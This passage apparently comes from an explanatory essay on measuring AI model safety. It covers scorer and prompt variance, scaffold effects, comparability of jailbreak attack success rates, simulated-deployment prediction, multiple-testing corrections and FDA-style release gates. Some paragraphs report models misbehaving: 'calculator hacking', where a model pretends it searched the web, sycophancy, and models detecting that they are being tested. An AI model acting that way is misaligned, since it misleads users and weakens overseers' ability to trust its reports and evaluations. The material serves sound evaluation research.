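Across the whole study, a model's failure rate varied with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when only the scorer changed, compared with 9.9 points when only the prompts changed. This is only suggestive evidence that scorers matter more than prompts, because the pattern held for eight of the 13 models (one-sided p = 0.05). But both figures are large compared with sampling noise, which has a standard error of 2.3 points for a test of 400 prompts at a 30% failure rate.

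The models' order changed less at the extremes than in the middle. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of this comparison because it marked nearly everything as a failure. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the altered models were always among the four least safe. The seven models in the upper middle of the ranking moved much more. A finance-specialised version of one model ranged over nine positions, depending on the prompts and scorer. Some of that movement could be sampling noise, because nearly tied models change places easily when the prompts change.

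Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly for fraud (average rank correlation 0.84), but the correlation was 0.29 for privacy and below 0.4 for political campaigning and hate. On those three topics, one benchmark's rankings for different harms were far more alike than different benchmarks' rankings for the same harm. The scorers disagreed most about borderline answers, such as one that explains how data breaches expose people but gives no usable steps. A buyer can therefore put more trust in a published ranking on fraud than in one on privacy, even if both tests have the same number of prompts.

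### Question format and surrounding software

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied two other design choices. Most benchmarks test a model alone, but companies often run it inside a scaffold, software that calls the model several times and combines the results. Gringras tested six leading models from February 2026, both alone and in three scaffolds, on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion) and telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The analysis used 60,112 scored responses.

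Two of the scaffolds raised the overall failure rate by 0.8 points. The third, which splits a question into parts and sends each in a separate call, raised it by 7.3 points. Much of that increase may come from the test itself, because three of the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions and the scaffold dropped the answer options from nearly all the separate calls. Putting the options back on two of the benchmarks recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, and none of it for a fifth.

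In a smaller experiment, five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The failure rate was about 5 points lower in open-ended form on social bias, 6 on truthfulness and 20 on sycophancy. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scorer.

The format also changed which model looked best on sycophancy:

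| Model | Sycophantic answers, multiple choice | Sycophantic answers, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 25.0% |

These rates come from only 70 questions. If we treat the questions as independent and the results as unpaired, each model's 15-point lead is slightly less than two standard errors. The 30-point swing between formats is about 2.6 standard errors, which is better evidence that the format affects the two models differently. But this is the most striking reversal in the experiment, so the true swing is probably smaller.

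Gringras then split the variance of all 60,112 results by source. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of it and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. The benchmark share is large mainly because every model fails more often on some benchmarks than on others, which doesn't affect the order of models that all take the same tests. For a ranking, it matters more that overall differences between models explained 1.5% of the variance, while models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others explained 1.9%. Scaffolds had a small effect on average but large effects in opposite directions on individual models. On sycophancy, the scaffold that splits questions raised the failure rate of Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and lowered that of Llama 4 by 18.8.

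### The generalizability coefficient

If an evaluator averaged the four benchmarks into one safety score, would the models keep their relative positions on a different set of benchmarks and scaffolds? Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, answers with a coefficient:

G = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_error)

Here σ²_model is the variance across models of each model's long-run average over all the benchmarks and scaffolds that might have been chosen. The error variance measures how much the particular choice of benchmarks and scaffolds shifts models relative to one another. A coefficient of 1 means that another choice would leave the models' relative positions unchanged, and a coefficient of 0 means that their positions don't help predict how they would compare under another choice.

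Gringras estimates the coefficient at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. This estimate and the estimated variance between models together imply that the models' long-run averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds an error of about 4.5 points to each model's score. Using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the estimated coefficient only to 0.51.

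The interval is so wide because σ²_model measures how much models differ, and the study has few models. Gringras excluded Gemini 3 Pro from this calculation because it had no valid sycophancy results, which left five. Even if an evaluator knew five models' long-run averages exactly, a 95% interval for the variance of the wider population of models would run from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate, or from 0.4 to 6 times with six models. Another method that can use all six gave a coefficient of 0.37 and an interval from 0 to 0.89. Thousands more responses from the same models would hardly narrow either interval.

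The results therefore show only that nobody can yet rely on this combined safety score to generalise, not that a combined score is unreliable. If the benchmarks measure separate traits, as the item response study of 192 models suggests, that would also explain a low coefficient without any fault in the benchmarks. A buyer who cares about exactly these four kinds of failure doesn't need the score to predict performance on others.

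### When attack success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that published attack success rates often can't support claims that one system is safer than another or that one attack is more effective. They say that comparing two rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each measures its quantity accurately.

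Many comparisons fail the first condition because the number of attempts differs. In one study, a new attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded on 89% of requests and an older attack on 31%. But the older attack had one attempt per request and the new one had 392. With that many attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no attack technique. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack techniques in an earlier study had reached 88% with about as many attempts, although the two studies used different judges. For the same reason, a developer who reports results from one attempt per request will appear to have a safer model than a competitor who counts a success if any of 50 attempts works.

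The second condition fails if the prompts aren't harmful. One set of supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one of them. Answering the other nine is helpful, but it lowers a model's measured safety.

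The second condition also fails if the scorer makes different mistakes on different models. If a scorer detects a share d of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe responses, then on average

measured rate = d × p + f × (1 − p)

In an example from the paper, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the scorer correctly scores 80% of each system's responses. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the scorer detects 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system.

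When failures are rare, false alarms are the scoring errors that matter most. Suppose A and B both complied with 2% of harmful requests, and the scorer detected 90% of these failures but wrongly flagged 1% of A's safe responses and 2% of B's. Their measured rates would be 2.8% and 3.8%, a gap as wide as the one in the three-model example. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models.

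They recommend reporting the scorer's accuracy separately for each model and correcting the rates if it differs. Rearranging the formula gives

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

The correction needs reliable human labels for a sample of each model's responses, which reintroduces sampling noise. Estimating a 1% false-alarm rate to within about one percentage point takes roughly 400 safe responses per model.

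### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Taking prompts from real use can make a test more representative. In July 2026, OpenAI researchers tried this on their own models (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They took conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI judge then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers measured how often each kind occurred in real conversations and compared those rates with the predictions. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models, with identifying details removed.

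When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only some of these kinds. On those, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is a weaker result, because even a crude forecast would reflect that some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others.

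For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than the cruder forecast that nothing would change from the previous model (p = 0.66), and it beat that forecast on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, including the tools available to the model. Without those differences, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

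Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. A separate detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

This method improves the choice of prompts but not the scoring. The same AI judge labelled the simulated and real replies, so an error it makes in both would not show up as a failed prediction. A simulation of a million conversations would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. A buyer could apply the method to its own past conversations, which should suit its purposes better than any public benchmark. Outsiders who lack such records can use public conversations, with less accuracy. With 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the method correctly predicted 64%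 of the time which of two models would misbehave less.

### Errors that cancel in a comparison

The main reply to the critics is that a choice between models depends on the gap between their failure rates, and design errors that affect both models partly cancel out. If a scorer wrongly flags an extra 1% of each model's responses, the gap hardly changes. If it misses a quarter of each model's failures, the gap shrinks by a quarter but the order stays the same. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives the standard terms for this distinction. Relative error changes the order of the things being rated, while absolute error also includes anything that raises or lowers all their scores together.

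Some of the most worrying figures are for absolute error. According to *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in how strictly AI judges score account for more than 94% of the variance in a model's result on MT-Bench under the default settings. Messing analysed AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, using responses from four models scored by three AI judges. Terms involving the judges made up 73% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the instructions on its own made up less than 0.5%. But if one judge scores both models, its general strictness cancels out in the comparison. Messing's analysis doesn't measure whether judges treat some models more strictly than others, so its intervals are better suited to claims about a failure rate than about the gap between two models.

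This cancellation doesn't help with a release gate, which compares one model's rate with a fixed limit. On the same ForbiddenQuestions answers, the rate was 12% under one scorer and 45% under another, so the choice of scorer can largely determine whether a model passes. A limit therefore means little unless it specifies the prompts and the scorer.

Comparisons remain exposed to errors that differ between models, like the false alarms on Claude 2.1. One way to reduce them is to show the judge both models' responses and ask which is better. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that judges often disagreed about which systems were better when they scored responses one at a time, but barely disagreed when they compared responses directly. However, the judges favoured whichever response came first, which raised a system's win rate by 8.6 points, so an evaluator has to run each comparison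 in both orders. The study covered general quality, not safety. Direct comparison may also help less when failures are rare, since most pairs would then consist of two refusals.

### When extra prompts stop helping

The errors that don't cancel can go into the confidence interval. The analyst treats the scorer as one draw from a population of reasonable scorers, just as the standard error treats each prompt as a draw from a population of prompts. The variance of the gap between two models is then roughly

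Var(gap) = s²/n + τ²/k

where n is the number of prompts and s² is the variance that a single prompt contributes. The number of scorers is k, and τ is the standard deviation of the gap across scorers. The formula leaves out disagreements between scorers over individual responses, which shrink as either number grows.

For harmful compliance in the three-model example, s²/n gives the familiar standard error of 1.1 points with 400 prompts. If τ were one point, the standard error of the gap between A and B would be:

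| Prompts per model | One scorer | Average of four scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,600 | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 6,400 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Unlimited | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |

The two terms are equal when n = k × s²/τ², which is about 490 prompts for one scorer. Beyond a few thousand prompts, adding more barely helps. With a single scorer, no number of prompts could make a gap of less than about two points statistically significant. With four scorers, a large enough test could just barely confirm A's one-point lead.

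At 400 prompts, sampling noise is still slightly the larger of the two errors. The critics' claim is therefore strongest for large benchmarks and for limits on a single model's rate. It is weaker for comparisons based on a few hundred prompts, where existing suites already lack the power to detect a halved failure rate. The answer also depends on τ, which few publishers report. A buyer can estimate τ by having several scorers label the same responses and calculating the gap under each. This requires no new responses from the models, but three scorers give only a rough estimate, because a 95% interval based on three values extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average instead of the usual 1.96.

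Anand's measurements show that the benefit of adding prompts can fall sharply. On MT-Bench with its own scoring instructions, two judges and 30 prompts gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.75. A single judge needed 77 prompts to match that and could not reach 0.80 with any number of prompts. Messing found a similar pattern on AILuminate, where three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while a much larger design at 120 times the cost cut it by only another 5%.

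Benchmarks can enter the formula in the same way, with a third term that shrinks as their number grows. But the result depends on which scorers and benchmarks someone decides are reasonable. Under Anand's own scoring instructions, the highest coefficient a single judge could reach on MT-Bench was 0.60 when the population included an outdated judge and a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with six current judges. Judges built on related models may also share blind spots, in which case their agreement makes the interval too narrow. The interval also can't account for harms that every benchmark leaves out. Messing's example is a toxicity test with no coded hate speech, which could produce a very precise failure rate for every kind of toxicity except that one.

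## Why the rules give different answers

Better benchmarks and larger tests would make the failure rates in the three-model example more accurate, but not all the rules would lead to the same choice. The table lists each rule's result for A, B and C, and the last column shows what each rule does when the test is too small to settle the question.

| Rule | Verdict | If the test is too small |
|---|---|---|
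| Lowest observed rate of harmful compliance | A, by less than one standard error | Picks the leader anyway |
| Corrected tests of all nine gaps | No order | Leaves the models unranked |
| Index with equal weights | B | Picks the leader anyway |
| Undominated set, using observed rates | A and B | Treats the rates as exact |
| Undominated set, requiring tests to show dominance | A, B and C | Keeps every model |
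| Severity of the worst answers to harmful requests | B | Picks the leader anyway |
| Limits on upper confidence bounds | B | Rejects the model |
| The same limits, corrected for three candidates | None | Rejects the model |
| Expected loss | B, or A if a harmful compliance costs over six times as much as any other failure | Picks the leader anyway |

No rule selects C alone, so the buyer is choosing between A, B and neither. Most of the differences between the rules come from whether a gain on one metric can offset a loss on another, who bears the burden of proof, and which comparisons the analyst treats as one family when correcting for multiple tests. Larger tests make the burden of proof and the correction matter less, because clear results pass either way, but they don't settle whether gains can offset losses.

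### Offsetting one kind of failure with another

An index and an expected-loss rule let B's lower rate of false refusals make up for its higher rate of harmful compliance, but dominance and release gates don't.

People who accept offsetting can argue that refusing it gives odd results. Under the buyer's limits, a model with true rates of 4.9%, 7.9% and 11.9% is acceptable, while a model with 5.1% harmful compliance and no other failures is not. Few buyers would prefer the first model. Drug regulators accept trade-offs too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in the 1998 guideline *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* that a drug's usefulness is always a question of balance between risk and benefit.

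The argument for release gates is that if gains on one metric can offset losses on another, a good total can conceal a serious loss. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) warns of the same problem with composite endpoints, which combine several outcomes into one measure. In one kidney trial, the composite was the first occurrence of a doubling of creatinine (a blood marker of kidney damage), kidney failure or death. Doublings made up 52% of these first events and deaths 29%. If a drug tested on patients with the same mix of events prevented a quarter of the doublings but caused a quarter more deaths, the number of first events would still fall by about 6%.

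Offsetting is also easier to justify in medicine, where the patient who risks the side effects is usually the one who may benefit. With an AI model, users gain when it refuses fewer harmless requests, but a harmful answer may hurt someone who never used it.

Agreeing on how bad each failure is relative to the others could settle this, but more test data can't. In the example, people who accept offsetting only have to agree whether a harmful compliance is more or less than six times as bad as the other failures. Records of what harmful answers led to would help. People who reject offsetting could agree on a maximum rate for each failure and allow trade-offs below it. The FDA has a similar compromise for composites, which is to test the total but always examine the components.

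### Who bears the burden of proof

The gate on upper confidence bounds is strict because it blocks a model unless the results show that the model is within the limit. A lenient gate blocks a model only if the results show that it exceeds the limit. With 400 cases, a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, the strict gate allows at most 12 failures and the lenient gate allows 27. C complied with 14 harmful requests, so on this metric it fails the strict gate and easily passes the lenient one.

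| True failure rate | Chance that the strict gate releases the model | Chance that the lenient gate releases it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 79% | nearly 100% |
| 4% | 19% | over 99% |
| 6% | under 1% | 77% |
| 8% | nearly 0% | 21% |

Weak tests make the strict gate block more acceptable models and the lenient gate release more unacceptable ones. With 100 cases, the strict gate would release the model with a 2.5% rate only 28% of the time, and the lenient gate would release the model with an 8% rate 72% of the time.

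The best argument for the strict gate is that it gives developers a reason to produce evidence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who has written that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency existed to motivate companies to research them. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) makes the related point that a regulator probably demands more evidence than a company would demand of itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would.

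But delaying a release can also do harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy, and that large companies can survive a delay that start-ups can't. This objection is strongest when tests are expensive. If each test case costs little, a developer can run more of them to reduce the delay. With about 2,700 cases, the strict gate would have an 80% chance of releasing the model with a 4% rate.

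The two sides could settle much of this by agreeing on the cost of each mistake. Let R be how many times worse it is to release an unacceptable model than to hold back an acceptable one. Minimising expected loss then means releasing the model only if

P(unacceptable, given the data) < 1 / (1 + R)

Requiring this probability to be below 5% makes sense if R is 19. The 40% threshold in AGO's stricter setting implies that promoting a worse version is only 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Someone who knows R still needs a prior, which requires some idea of how often new models turn out to be unacceptable.

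FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked companies to show that new drugs for type 2 diabetes didn't raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events too much. The measure was the risk ratio, the rate of these events with the new drug divided by the rate in a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The FDA added that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8.

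Twelve years later, the FDA withdrew the rule. Its draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) reported that none of the completed trials had found a higher risk of ischemic events, which are caused by blocked blood flow, and some had found a lower risk of cardiovascular events. The FDA had asked for these trials, and their results allowed it to relax the burden of proof. In place of the rule, the draft recommended a minimum amount of safety data, including at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug.

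A staged rule like this could also work for replacing AI models. The developer would estimate the ratio of the new model's failure rate to the old model's and check the upper end of its interval. If both models had a true failure rate of 3%, the developer would need about 1,500 cases per model for an 80% chance of getting the upper end below 1.8, and about 7,400 for 1.3. In the example, replacing C with B would narrowly miss the 1.8 threshold on harmful compliance, because the upper end is 1.83 even though B had 12 failures to C's 14.

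### Which comparisons count as one family

The clearest gap in the example is between B and C on false refusals (p = 0.014). Whether it is significant depends on which comparisons are in the family, even though B's and C's responses do not change. It is significant as a single test and in a family of the three pairs on that metric, where the Bonferroni threshold is 0.017, but not in the family of all nine comparisons. If the developer had also tested two unpublished models on false refusals, that metric alone would have ten pairs and a threshold of 0.005, and the gap would not be significant there either.

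Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues for small families of tests. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting its own hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, however many other tests someone runs. Rubin considers correction necessary only for a joint claim that any one significant result would support, such as "the models differ on at least one safety metric". A buyer who only wants to know whether B refuses fewer harmless requests than C would lose power for no reason by correcting for eight other comparisons.

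This rule is weak because a developer can describe almost any set of tests as separate questions. *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that tests three doses of a drug, finds a significant effect for only one, and proposes to market that dose. The company could say that it tested three separate hypotheses and needed no correction. Hoffmann and colleagues would require a correction because the company singled out that dose for its small p-value. Their general rule is that a family consists of all the tests from which someone chooses results to emphasise based on significance.

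The rule can also make a family of tests smaller. In one example from Hoffmann and colleagues, researchers plan an animal experiment with 96 tests, but only eight of the results could change what they emphasise, so they correct for eight. Under the same rule, an AI developer who announces the one significant result out of nine should correct for nine. A leaderboard that gives all nine equal prominence doesn't have to correct them, but its readers will probably pick out the significant ones, so Hoffmann and colleagues suggest publishing corrected p-values as well.

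Another argument against large families is specific to safety. The FDA's 1998 guideline accepts corrections for tests of harm, but notes that missing a real harm is usually the greater concern. A correction makes it harder to reject the starting assumption, so its effect depends on the burden of proof. Under the lenient gate, the starting assumption is that the model is safe enough. A Bonferroni correction for ten metrics would raise the threshold for blocking a model from 28 failures to 33, so a dangerous model would be more likely to pass because the evaluator had looked for more kinds of harm.

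Agreeing on the claim before testing would settle most disputes about metrics and models. Unpublished attempts are harder to deal with, because outsiders can't correct for tests they don't know about. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who don't register a study in advance can often convince themselves and others that they always meant to focus on the result that came out well. With a complete log of evaluation runs, outsiders would know how many tests to correct for.

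### How the FDA ties the correction to the claim

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA bases the correction on what counts as success in a trial. Each main case in the guidance corresponds to a rule for choosing an AI model.

| What counts as success | Example in medicine | Correction | Counterpart for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every endpoint succeeds | A migraine drug relieves both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom | None | A release gate |
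| Any one endpoint succeeds | A burn treatment speeds healing or reduces scarring | Required | A claim to be safer on at least one metric |
| Endpoints succeed in a fixed order | A secondary endpoint counts only after the primary one succeeds | None, but testing stops at the first failure | Comparing two models on the most important metric first |
| A combined endpoint succeeds | Fewer patients have a heart attack, have a stroke or die | None for the combined result | A safety index |

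This explains why B can pass all three limits without a correction while none of the nine comparisons between models is significant after one.

Testing the metrics in a fixed order avoids the correction but makes the result depend on the order. If the buyer compares B with C on false refusals first and prompt injection second, the difference in false refusals counts (p = 0.014) and testing stops at prompt injection (p = 0.063). A buyer who starts with harmful compliance stops there (p = 0.69) and establishes no differences. The FDA gives an example in which a p-value of 0.001 doesn't count because the endpoint before it had a p-value of 0.59.

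The FDA also rejects suggestions to test each endpoint at a significance level of 6% or 7% instead of 5% to make up for the power lost when every endpoint has to succeed, because this would weaken the evidence on each one. It advises companies to think carefully before requiring more than two endpoints to succeed. An AI developer with ten safety metrics can't require only two without ignoring some hazards, so it needs larger tests.

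The guidance is mainly about proving that a drug works. The closest equivalent for AI is a developer's claim that a model is safe, since both claims help the seller. Searching for unknown harms is a different task. FDA slides distinguish between analyzing harms that researchers have reason to expect before a trial, searching descriptively for any others, and following up on surprises. An AI evaluator could set limits for known hazards, search for new ones without correcting for multiple comparisons, and then confirm anything suspicious on fresh cases.

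### When developers choose the tests and models keep changing

The FDA's approach depends on conditions AI developers often don't meet. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug regulator can identify the product, knows most of the harms to look for, and can tell when a company is running a trial, because every drug under study in the United States must be registered. They doubt that simple approval rules would suit frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are poorly understood.

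The choice of tests is the more serious statistical problem. A gate can do without a correction only if the developer can't choose which tests count after running them. A model that far exceeds one limit would pass every time if its developer could leave that metric out. The FDA asks companies to name their endpoints and analyses in advance and not to change the plan once they know which patients received the drug. Registering a plan in advance gives less protection with a public benchmark, because a developer can run the benchmark privately first. Registration would work better if an outside evaluator held the test cases and kept a record of every attempt.

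The FDA's guidance covers the endpoints of a single trial. It doesn't address studies that evaluate several drugs for one disease, which would be closer to comparing several models. Frequent releases create a further difficulty. If a developer released a model every month and tested each one at the 5% level, and all 12 were just over the limit, the chance of at least one passing would be 46%, assuming the tests were independent. Rubin's argument would not require a correction for multiple tests, because each release is a separate decision, but a regulator responsible for the whole year might still want one.

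The staged rule for diabetes drugs would also be hard to apply to a model that lasts only a month, since its successor could arrive before the second stage ended. Developers could combine evidence from several versions, but only if the versions were similar enough for old results to apply to new ones. The EU's Code of Practice deals with part of this problem by requiring developers who sign it to state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold, and to keep monitoring the model after release. If the risks become unacceptable, these developers must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

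Applying any of these rules requires a published standard, and the United States seems to lack one for frontier models. According to a 2026 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, the government's evaluation process kept models off the market and later let them return, yet "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Without a stated limit and confidence level, a developer can't work out how many test cases it needs.
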